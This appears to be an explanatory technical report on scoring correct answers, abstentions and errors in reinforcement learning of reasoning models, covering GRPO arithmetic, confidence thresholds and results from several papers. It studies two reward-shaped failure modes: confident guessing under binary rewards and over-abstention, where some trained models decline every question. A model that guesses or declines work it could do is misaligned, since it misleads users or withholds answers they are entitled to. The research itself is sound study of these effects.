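# Partial credit for "I don't know" and partly correct answers in reinforcement learning of reasoning models

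## Three outcomes and how reinforcement learning scores them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of language models use it heavily on problems whose answers a program can check, especially in mathematics and coding. The resulting models, called reasoning models, write out their working before answering. On each problem, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, which means declining to answer, usually with some form of "I don't know". The points that developers assign to these three outcomes largely determine whether the trained model ever says that it does not know.

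In this report, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores *a* (the abstention credit) and a wrong answer scores −λ, where λ is the error penalty. Papers use different scales, but their schemes all fit this form because dividing the three scores by the same positive number does not change which outcome scores highest. The most common choice is a binary reward, which sets both *a* and λ to 0, so a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. A scheme with separate values for all three outcomes is called a three-value reward or, in many papers, a ternary reward.

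### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose a model is being trained on the question of how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible output. A rollout is one complete output sampled from the policy, including the working and the final line. Training samples several rollouts for each problem. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight, and some runs sample many more. In this example, two of eight rollouts end in 400, five end in some other number, and one ends in "I don't know".

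A verifier then grades each rollout. For a problem like this one, it can be a few lines of code that extract the final number and compare it with a reference answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published training recipe, named this setup reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Until then, the reward for language models usually came from a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. RLVR replaces that network with a check of the output. The recipe gave 10 points for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise, which is the binary reward on a larger scale.

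Raw scores do not yet tell the training algorithm what to do with a rollout. It needs to know whether a score is good or bad for this particular problem. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains an additional network to estimate that. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others drawn for the same problem:

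advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Under the binary reward, two of the eight scores are 1 and six are 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the two correct rollouts each have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each have −0.58. In general, if a share *s* of the group is correct, a correct rollout has an advantage of √((1−*s*)/*s*) and any other has −√(*s*/(1−*s*)) (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026, *When Right Meets Wrong*). The update then raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in the rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the rest. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing these probabilities. Training repeats this cycle thousands of times on other problems.

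*Dr. GRPO*, a widely used variant that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed, subtracts the group mean from the reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25. The argument for this is that dividing gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always or almost never gets right. The practical effect is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the two methods on grade-school maths problems with a one-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO did better by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points on two random seeds, but that is roughly the gap between the seeds. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing by output length, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leaving out the standard deviation.

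Many runs add a KL anchor, a penalty on the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model it started from. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The original GRPO puts the penalty in the training loss rather than the reward, so it doesn't change the advantages. In the experiments of *Tulu 3*, a weaker anchor let the policy drift further, and further drift usually went with lower average scores across the whole set of benchmarks. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the anchor, arguing that the penalty was there to keep the policy close to the outputs on which a learned reward model was accurate, and that a rule-based verifier doesn't have this limitation. An anchor also holds the policy near its initial rate of "I don't know", whether or not that rate was sensible.

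### Why a binary reward pays for guessing

Let *p* be the chance that the policy gets a problem right if it answers. Under a binary reward, answering earns *p* on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero and ties with abstaining when *p* is zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves for binary graders in general that abstaining never scores higher on average. If abstaining instead earns *a* and a wrong answer loses λ, the two choices break even at *p* = (*a* + λ)/(1 + λ), which is 0 when *a* and λ are both 0.

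How much a model gains by guessing instead of saying "I don't know" depends on the question format. A blind guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 points on average. A blind guess at a whole number earns almost nothing, but models seldom guess blindly. A policy that has partly worked out the count below 1,000 may reach the correct answer, 400, one time in five. Guessing then earns 0.2 points on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

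GRPO makes the bias easy to see, because it works group by group. Here are the eight rollouts again, scored first with the binary reward and then with a three-value reward in which *a* = 0 and λ = 1:

| Final line | Rollouts | Binary reward | Advantage | Three-value reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.60 |
| Another number | 5 | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.73 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.44 |

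With the binary reward, the update pushes the abstention down exactly as hard as the wrong answers. If none of the eight rollouts had been correct, their rewards would have been equal, every advantage would have been zero, and the group would not have changed the policy. The update therefore directly lowers an abstention's probability when another rollout in its group is correct, and otherwise has no direct effect on it. With the three-value reward, the update raises the same abstention's probability because the group's mean reward is below zero. If five of the eight had been correct and two wrong, the mean would have been positive and the update would have lowered the abstention's probability, which is roughly what one would want.

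Penalizing wrong answers does not help by itself, because the gap between the rewards for an abstention and a wrong answer is what matters. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, including abstentions, which left no gap. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, these rewards give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

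Their results support the argument. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory and got 40.1% right and 44.5% wrong, abstaining on the other 15% or so. After training with the binary reward, it got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong, and never abstained. If nothing else had changed, about one in six of the new guesses would have been right. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with wrong answers rising from 48.1% to 64.5% and correct ones from 30.6% to 35.3%. Both models are small, and the experiment does not show how a much larger one would behave under the same reward, though the arithmetic does not depend on size.

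### From benchmark to training signal

Binary scoring came into training largely from benchmarks. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, looks at four that have dominated comparisons between models: MMLU and HellaSwag (multiple-choice), HumanEval (code), and GSM8K (grade-school maths). All four give zero for declining to answer. While a benchmark is used only to rank finished models, its scoring has an indirect effect, through the developer's choice of which model to release. Once its problems are used as training data for reinforcement learning, the same scoring rule sets the advantages directly.

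This reuse is common. *Tulu 3* used the training sets of GSM8K and MATH, a collection of competition problems, and put the same worked examples before each question as in its evaluations. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also trained on MATH, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Ravikumar also argues that the habit of guessing spreads beyond the training problems. The main evidence is from Yin and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning on GSM8K made models more likely to call software tools they did not have, although GSM8K contains no tools. Ravikumar interprets this as a policy of always producing a number turning into a policy of always producing something. This is a reasonable conjecture, but the mechanism has not been established. Yin and colleagues trace the effect to changes in the model's internal representations, and Ravikumar's position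 paper reports no training experiments of its own. It also concedes that later training for honesty has improved abstention in deployed models. The narrower point, that declining to answer earns zero both on the leaderboard and in training, can be established without an experiment.

The scoring rule affects how models rank. Ravikumar rescored the published results of eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, deducting one point for each wrong answer and giving zero for an abstention. GPT-4o, second on accuracy with 38.2% correct and 60.8% wrong, fell to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which attempted only a quarter of the questions. Every model scored below zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked first. Such a score can therefore mislead if read without the abstention rate.

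### Three things called "unknown"

The word "unknown" turns up in this literature in three senses, and they call for different scores.

The problem about numbers below 1,000 has an answer that a competent model finds, so an output of "I don't know" reflects the model's limits. This abstention receives a score of *a*.

Sometimes, though, "Unknown" is the correct answer. If a bag holds 12 red marbles and some blue ones, no model can work out the total from that information, so "Unknown" should earn 1 and a confident number should earn −λ. Ravikumar makes a similar distinction between questions that have no answer in the situation at hand (such as the current time in a named village, with no clock or search tool available) and questions that a particular model can't answer. A dataset can label the first kind, but the second kind differs between models and changes within a training run as the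 policy improves.

Some training methods blur the distinction between the two. One baseline in Wei and colleagues samples 256 responses to each training question and, if none is right, replaces the reference answer with "I don't know". This label depends on what the model could answer when it was sampled, so it becomes outdated once the model learns the answer.

The third sense concerns the verifier. If the correct answer is 400 and a rollout ends in "4 × 10²", a program that compares strings of digits may fail to match them. The model gave the right answer without expressing any doubt, so the uncertainty is only in the grading. Most RLVR set-ups have no separate outcome for this. The rule in *Tulu 3* gives 0 to any output that the checker cannot confirm, so an unreadable answer scores the same as a wrong one. On MATH, trying three answer-extraction formats instead of one sometimes raised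 reported scores by up to 10 points. Language models that act as judges also make errors, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that they sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions to maths problems.

Reference answers can be wrong too. An audit that Ravikumar cites found errors in 6.49% of MMLU questions on average and in 57% of those on virology. A model that declines to answer such a question scores no better than one that answers it badly, while a model that repeats the labeller's mistake is marked correct.

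### From knowledge graphs to language models

The three-value reward is older than reasoning models. Godin, Kumar and Mittal (2019), in *Learning When Not to Answer*, used it for an agent that answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of entities joined by labelled relations. To find the capital of France, for example, the agent started at the entry for France and took up to three steps to try to reach Paris. Earlier systems always gave an answer. But in a dataset from Amazon's Alexa, 15.6% of the answers could not be reached in the permitted number of steps, so Godin and colleagues added a "no answer" move that the agent could choose at any point. No questions were labelled as unanswerable, so the agent had to learn when to choose this move from the rewards alone.

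They first considered rewarding "no answer" as much as a correct answer, but report that an agent trained this way learns to decline every question. After a coarse search, they settled on rewards of 10 for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −0.1 for a wrong answer, or *a* = 0 and λ = 0.01 in the common form. On FB15k-237, a public dataset, the agent then answered 58% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 24.75% to 40.11%. Correct answers as a share of all questions fell by only 1.3 percentage points. On the Alexa data, the agent answered 40% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were correct rose from 16.77% to 38.92%.

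These figures are good, but the agent was not simply choosing the option with the higher expected reward. With a penalty that small, answering has the higher expected reward once the chance of being right passes about 1%, yet the agent declined over 40% of FB15k-237. When Godin and colleagues cut the reward for a correct answer to 0.625, which raises that threshold to about 14%, the agent answered almost nothing. This is probably because an untrained agent in a graph of 14,505 entities is wrong nearly every time, so "no answer" brings more reward than its other moves well before it has learned to find anything.

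Researchers returned to the idea in 2025 for language models. Wei and colleagues combined GRPO with scores of 1, 0 and −1, and several other groups published three-value schemes within about a year. Jha and colleagues credit the 2019 work and note that it predates language models trained to follow instructions. They kept λ at 1 and varied *a* from −0.95 to 0.3.

The graph agent could pick "no answer" from a fixed menu, but a language model abstains in free text, so the verifier has to recognise the phrase. Jha and colleagues added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option on multiple-choice medical questions. On maths problems, they instructed the model to put those words in the final-answer box unless it was certain. The policy must also sometimes produce the phrase on its own, because an abstention that never appears among the rollouts never receives an advantage, whatever the value of *a*.

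## How the point values set the confidence needed to answer

Let *p* again be the chance that an answer is right. Answering earns 1 point with probability *p* and loses λ points otherwise, so its expected score is *p* − λ(1 − *p*), which simplifies to (1 + λ)*p* − λ. Abstaining earns *a* every time. Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the answering threshold:

*t* = (*a* + λ) ÷ (1 + λ)

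Answering earns more on average than abstaining when the model's probability of being right is above *t*, and less when it is below. The threshold *t* is the gap in points between abstaining and being wrong, divided by the gap between being right and being wrong. If abstaining scores exactly halfway between a right and a wrong answer, the threshold is therefore 0.5, whatever the actual point values are.

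The rule predates language models by decades. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow studied when a pattern-recognition system, such as one that reads printed characters, should refuse to classify an input. Chow's rule is to reject the input when the probability of the most likely class falls below a limit that depends on the costs of an error, a rejection and a correct classification. Replacing costs with points gives the formula above.

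The table applies it to six schemes, with each scheme's point values listed in the order correct, abstain, wrong. The last two columns are for a question that the model would get right 60% of the time.

| Scheme | Threshold *t* | Expected score for answering | Better choice at *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | Answer |
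| (1, 0.3, −1) | 0.65 | 0.2 | Abstain |
| (1, 0, −9) | 0.9 | −3 | Abstain |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | Abstain |

Under (1, 1, 0), a correct answer and an abstention each earn 1 point, and a wrong answer earns 0. Answering ties with abstaining only when the model is certain to be right, so a model loses nothing by always abstaining. The graph agent of Godin and colleagues ended up always abstaining under this scheme.

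### The same rule on different scales

Doubling every score in (1, 0.5, 0) and then subtracting 1 gives (1, 0, −1). Neither step changes which choice has the higher expected score, so half credit for abstaining and a one-point penalty for errors favor the same choice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise treats error penalties and partial credit for abstaining as equivalent. Any scheme in which abstaining scores less than a correct answer can be rescaled and shifted to an equivalent one with *a* = 0. For example, (1, 0.3, −1) becomes roughly (1, 0, −1.86).

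The two schemes remain equivalent under GRPO because subtracting the group's mean removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the doubling. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, the abstention gets an advantage of +0.44 under both schemes. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so every advantage under (1, 0.5, 0) is half as large as under the other scheme.

The two schemes are no longer equivalent once training adds a reward with its own scale. Suppose a run gives 0.2 points for putting a final answer in the required box, and an abstention written as plain text misses this bonus. Under (1, 0.5, 0), the expected reward for answering is now *p* + 0.2, compared with 0.5 for abstaining, so the threshold falls to 0.3. Under (1, 0, −1), it falls only to 0.4. If abstentions get the bonus too, the threshold stays at 0.5 in both schemes, but the bonus is still twice as large under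 the first scheme relative to the reward gap between correct and wrong answers.

A KL anchor has a similar effect if training subtracts it from the reward, as in the standard objective that *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) starts from. The coefficient β sets the anchor's strength. For example, a starting model might abstain on a question 1% of the time and have a 20% chance of being right if it answered. If training can change only how often the model abstains, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of abstaining by e^(*d*/β), where *d* is how many more points abstaining earns than answering, on average. Here *d* is 0.3 under (1, 0.5, 0) and 0.6 under (1, 0, −1). With β = 0.1, the best policy abstains 17% of the time under the first scheme and 80% under the second. The original GRPO avoids this problem because it rescales the rewards before adding the anchor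 to the loss.

### The guessing floor

A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining on such a question can score better than guessing only if the threshold is above 0.25. The scheme (1, 0.2, 0) gives points for abstaining, but its threshold of 0.2 is too low to encourage it here. A model that knows nothing about the question earns 0.25 points on average by guessing and 0.2 by abstaining.

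With λ fixed at 1, as in the experiments of Jha and colleagues, the threshold is higher than the 0.25 chance of guessing correctly among four substantive options only if *a* is above −0.5. Their lowest value of *a*, −0.95, gives a threshold of 0.025, so a model that maximizes its score would never abstain on a question with four such options.

Older versions of the SAT, the American college admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. This puts the threshold for answering at 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2, the success rate of a blind guess. A student with no idea could guess or leave a blank and expect the same score. A student who could rule out one option gained about 0.06 points on average by guessing among the other four. The penalty removed the reward for blind guessing without discouraging informed guesses. Its threshold was much lower than that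 of a scoring rule that rewards answering only when the student is probably right.

Open-ended questions have almost no floor, so one threshold can produce many abstentions on them and none on multiple-choice questions.

### Putting the threshold in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the confidence threshold in each question, since a model otherwise has no way to tell which one the grader uses. The added instruction begins "Answer only if you are > t confident" and explains that a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. Putting λ = *t*/(1 − *t*) and *a* = 0 into the threshold formula gives *t*, so the penalty matches the instruction. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. (For 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A threshold of 0 is ordinary binary grading, and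 the instruction can then be replaced by a request for a best guess.

The ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, but this varies with the application and the user, so developers are unlikely to agree on one number. If the question states the threshold, the grading is fair even when the number is arbitrary, and one model can in principle do best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. The paper proposes adding the penalties to mainstream benchmarks, such as the software-repair test SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the leading benchmarks still reward guessing. A 2026 paper in *Nature* uses the term "open rubric" for questions that disclose their scoring.

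Training a model to follow a stated threshold has proved difficult. An early method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put randomly chosen thresholds in the prompts and trained the model with the matching penalties, but the trained model made errors at about the same rate whatever threshold it was given. He, He and colleagues (2026) reproduced this failure in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* and traced it to two causes.

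One cause is the division by the standard deviation in GRPO. If a group contains two correct and six wrong answers, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether the penalty for a mistake is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare and became rarer during training. The other cause is the penalty itself, which grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, so removing only the division lets the questions with the highest thresholds dominate the updates.

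Their method, RLEC, keeps the subtraction of the mean, drops the division, and multiplies all three scores by (1 − *t*)^*b*. The break-even point stays at *t* for any value of *b*. With *b* = 1, the scores become 1 − *t* for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t* for a mistake, so no penalty exceeds 1 point. Training starts at *b* = 0, where high thresholds produce strong updates, and moves steadily to *b* = 1, where the updates are milder. When He and colleagues instead fixed *b* at 1, the model hardly distinguished one threshold from another, although the scores still implied the same decision rule. With *b* fixed at 0, it distinguished them early in training, but its abstention rate swung sharply. Rescaling the scores can therefore determine whether training finds the best policy, even though it doesn't change what that policy is.

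He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 30,000 maths and factual questions, with stated confidence thresholds between 0 and 0.9. For the 4-billion-parameter model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the average share of questions it declined to answer across eight benchmarks from about 19% to 49%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, but this means that about 19% of its answers were still wrong at a threshold of 0.9, nearly twice the 10% that the threshold allows.

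The results were best in mathematics. On problems from the AIME, an American competition, abstention rose steadily as the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, and accuracy on the answered problems generally met or exceeded the threshold. This continued up to 0.95, beyond the range used in training. The number of wrong answers also fell much faster than the number of correct ones.

The 30-billion-parameter model did worse on factual recall. It got 8.3% right on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, when it had to answer everything. When thresholds were stated, its accuracy fell short of them by 0.368 on average, compared with 0.372 for a model trained with the binary reward. It abstained more, which cut its losses by more than half on a score where declining everything earns 0, but most of the answers it still gave were wrong. The shortfall on SimpleQA Verified barely shows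 in the pooled results for all eight benchmarks, where the average is 0.001, because that benchmark contributes few of the questions.

### A benchmark with a threshold of one half

AA-Omniscience is a prominent leaderboard that penalizes errors. Its original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models work without search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong, which is vaguer than a stated threshold. Another language model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The index is

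100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The (1, 0, −1) scheme has a confidence threshold of 0.5. Partly correct answers score 0, the same as abstentions. If the reference answer is 24.8, an answer of "25" counts as partly correct, so it doesn't lose a point as a wrong answer would.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it did not get right, which gives an index of about −10. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a program that declined every question would have come fourth. Even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

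Scores have risen a lot since then. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Version 1.1 removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The improvement since 2025 is therefore probably larger than the difference in scores.

The ranking depends heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46, so it is wrong on about 22% of the questions. Carbon answers wrongly on only 11% of the questions it doesn't get right, which, with its index of 54, implies that it is right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. Under binary scoring, Fable would lead by nine points. The two would tie at a penalty of a little over half a point, and larger penalties would put Carbon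 further ahead. It would therefore be reasonable for a buyer to choose Fable if they can easily check its answers, and Carbon otherwise.

In its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, uses accuracy and hallucination rate instead of this index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the overall score and gives another 5% to the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The break-even confidence then varies between models because it depends on how the model did on all the other questions. For a model with Carbon's record, it is about 0.58.

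### Giving up partway through

A reasoning model may write thousands of words before its final answer, and its chance of being right changes as it writes. Davidov and colleagues apply the threshold at every token rather than only to the finished answer. They score a correct answer 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention *a*, so the threshold is *a*. They estimate the chance that the current attempt will end in a correct answer, and stop the attempt when this chance falls below *a*.

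The estimate comes from a small network trained on the model's internal activations, using only whether each finished attempt turned out to be right. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 got 16% right without abstaining. When the threshold was high enough to stop 90% of attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baselines. Qwen2.5 rose from 43% to 91% at the same setting, compared with 75% for the best baseline. But because only one question in ten was answered, the share of all problems that Phi-3 answered correctly fell from 16% to about 6%.

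Under the formula, a higher *a* stops more attempts and leaves those more likely to be correct, so accuracy among the answers rises. The paper's results also suggest this, although its text says that a lower *a* gives higher accuracy.

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, their rule never scores worse than always finishing. It can still stop too soon. Suppose *a* = 0.5, the current chance of success is 0.4, and the next line of working will show whether the approach succeeds. Stopping now earns 0.5. Writing one more line and stopping only if the approach fails earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. They call this the "option value of waiting" and show that it disappears when attempts that look hopeless never recover. Because the scoring doesn't penalise tokens, the way to maximise points is to finish every attempt and decide at the end. The reason to stop early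 is to save computing time. A rule that decides before the model writes anything saves the most. Their rule kept 63–86% of those savings when 10% of attempts ended in abstention and 92–95% when 90% did.

### What the formula assumes

The threshold formula describes an agent that can tell how likely it is to be right and chooses the option with the higher expected score. An agent that misjudges its chances can make bad decisions even with the right threshold. For example, a model might behave as if it had a 70% chance of being right on questions where the true figure is 40%. Under (1, 0, −1), it would answer, since a 70% chance would gain an average of 0.4 points per question, but it would actually lose an average of 0.2.

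If both assumptions hold, accuracy on the answered questions can't fall below *t*, because it is an average of chances that are all at least *t*. He and colleagues derive this result but describe it as idealized behaviour that a trained model may not match. The threshold can't be inferred from the accuracy either, since a model that is right on 80% of its answers may be using a threshold of 0.5 on mostly easy questions.

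The first assumption may not hold for reasoning models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that models are often well calibrated just after pretraining, the initial stage of learning to predict text, meaning that the probabilities they assign match how often they are right. After reinforcement learning, they may no longer be well calibrated. The paper illustrates this with reprinted charts for GPT-4 before and after that stage.

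The formula also assumes that the grading is correct. If a verifier rejects 10% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has only an 81% chance of being marked right. At *t* = 0.5, this raises the confidence needed to about 0.56, which is tolerable. At *t* = 0.9, the confidence needed rises to 1, so no uncertain answer is worth giving. High thresholds therefore require very accurate verifiers. They also require mistakes to be roughly equally serious, since λ is the same for a wrong last digit and a dangerous drug dose.

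Reinforcement learning does not give the policy this rule to follow, so the trained behaviour may not come close to it. The graph agent of Godin and colleagues, for example, declined to answer far more often than its threshold warranted.

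## What models learned under fixed three-value rewards

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 trained language models with fixed scores for correct answers, abstentions and errors. Their results show how closely trained behaviour follows the threshold. Wei and colleagues mainly used (1, 0, −1). Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, raised the penalty for errors as high as 20, while Jha and colleagues kept it at 1 and varied the abstention credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave abstentions the same score as correct answers, which in theory should produce a model that always abstains.

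Every response is correct, wrong or an abstention, so where a paper gives the percentages for only two of these, the third figure here is 100% minus their sum.

### A one-point penalty on factual questions

The earlier CRAG figures for Llama 3.1 8B came from tests in which the model answered from memory. Wei and colleagues also trained and tested it with up to 50 web pages per question, not all of them helpful:

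| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-value, *a* = −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Three-value, *a* = 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Three-value, *a* = 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Compared with the binary reward, the scheme with *a* = 0 lowered the share of correct answers by 3.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 20.1 points, so on net about five in six of the added abstentions replaced errors. Without web pages, the same scheme gave 38.7% correct answers, 16.3% wrong answers and 45.0% abstentions. Qwen2.5 7B ended at 24.9% correct, 8.7% wrong and 66.4% abstentions. Its share of correct answers was about ten points lower than with the binary reward, while Llama's was only four points lower.

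Wei and colleagues conclude that a credit of 0 for abstaining is best because it gives the highest "truthfulness score", the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. But that score is also the training reward for *a* = 0, so the comparison favours that setting. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with *a* = 0.5 scores higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The model trained with *a* = 0 beats the one trained with *a* = −0.5 even when an abstention loses half a point.

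These totals do not show whether the model abstains on the right questions. Wei and colleagues tracked the share of abstentions during training in two kinds of rollout group. It rose in groups that contained abstentions and wrong answers but no correct ones, and fell in groups that contained an abstention and at least one correct answer. They say the second kind penalizes abstaining, but this is only partly true, because the abstention had a positive advantage in the earlier example with two correct and five wrong answers. A group's kind also depends on what the policy happened to sample, so the two trends do not follow fixed sets of questions.

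The other test used hard questions that almost no method got right. The three-value model abstained on 84.5% of these and answered the other 15.5% wrongly, while the binary-reward model was wrong on nearly all of them. This is good evidence of how the models handle questions outside their knowledge. But the test can't measure over-abstention, which is abstaining on questions the model would have got right often enough for answering to have a higher expected reward.

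Adding information about the model's knowledge to the reward did not help. In one variant, Wei and colleagues took the training questions that their 256-sample test had marked as unknown to the model and gave a reward of 1 for abstaining and −1 for any other response, even a correct answer. Llama ended up answering 54.6% of questions correctly and 21.9% incorrectly, and abstaining on 23.5%, which was slightly worse than with the plain scheme. They attribute this to the labels being outdated.

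The choice of verifier mattered far more. When a rule-based check replaced the language model that graded answers during training, Llama abstained on 96.4% of questions and got the other 3.6% wrong. A factual answer can be worded in many ways, so the rules probably rejected many correct answers, which would make answering earn less reward on average than abstaining.

Although training used only CRAG, the effect carried over to other tests. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, Llama trained with the three-value reward and given retrieved documents got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong and abstained on 69.1%. The binary-reward version got 26.1% right and 73.7% wrong and abstained on 0.2%, so the more cautious three-value model gave over two-fifths fewer correct answers. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, the three-value model got 84.6% right and 12.7% wrong and abstained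 on 2.7%, compared with 83.0%, 16.3% and 0.7% for the untrained model.

Larger models changed less. On CRAG, Llama 3.3 70B's error rate fell by nine percentage points, from 26.4% to 17.3%, compared with 24 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the larger model also made fewer errors to begin with. Its abstention rate rose from 15.1% to 24.8%, and its share of correct answers went from 58.5% to 57.9%.

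### Raising the penalty for errors

In their method, Reinforced Hesitation, Mohamadi and colleagues keep *a* at 0 and train a separate model for each value of λ. Their first experiments used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each islander either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out from their statements which islanders lie. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on 80,000 puzzles with five to seven islanders, using Dr. GRPO, eight rollouts per puzzle and no KL anchor.

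With no penalty, the model got about 84% of the puzzles right and 16% wrong, and almost never abstained. At λ = 1, it got 77.5% right, got about 3% wrong, and abstained on 19.5%, far more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones. At λ = 10, it abstained on about a third of the puzzles, and the reported scores imply that it got about 66% right and 0.5% wrong.

In the λ = 10 run, the model was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles at about step 80 of 312. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of them, but still on over 95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take this drop as a sign that the model was learning when to abstain and had not lost its ability to solve puzzles. The length limit may have contributed to the early abstentions. At the start of training, a quarter of the outputs on easy puzzles and 90% on hard ones ran past 4,096 tokens, and each overrun lost the model at least 5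 points at this penalty. A short "I don't know" was therefore the safe choice until the model learned to write more concisely.

At λ = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything, which scores 0. The scores did not call for this. When an error costs 20 points, the model from the λ = 10 run still averages 0.56 per puzzle, so a much better policy was within reach of the same network. (That figure also settles a conflict within the paper, where an appendix caption puts wrong answers at 10–15% for penalties of 10 or more. With 10% wrong answers, the average would have been below −1.)

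The trade-off was gentler in ordinary mathematics. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 4B on the two hardest levels of MATH and tested it on 2,538 problems:

| λ | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

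Raising the error penalty λ from 0 to 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 1 to 2 lost about nine correct answers for each error avoided, so the model trained at λ = 1 scores slightly better than the one trained at λ = 2, even when the penalty for an error is 2 points. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 reduced correct answers by 19 percentage points and errors by 2.5. That is a loss of between seven and eight correct answers per error avoided, which is still worthwhile if an error really warrants a 10-point penalty.

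These error rates are somewhat too high, because 10% to 21% of the answers marked wrong differed from the reference only in notation. But Mohamadi and colleagues chose which checkpoint of each run to report by its reward on the same 2,538 problems, which tends to make the results look better than they are.

The unpenalized model got 33.6% right on the 154 problems that the λ = 1 model mostly declined, compared with 88.5% overall, so the λ = 1 model was mostly abstaining on problems that were hard for the unpenalized model. The λ = 10 model mostly declined 878 problems, and the unpenalized model got 75.2% of these right. With a penalty of ten points per error, declining them was still the better choice on average, but it lost about three correct answers for every error avoided, which a user who minds errors less might not want.

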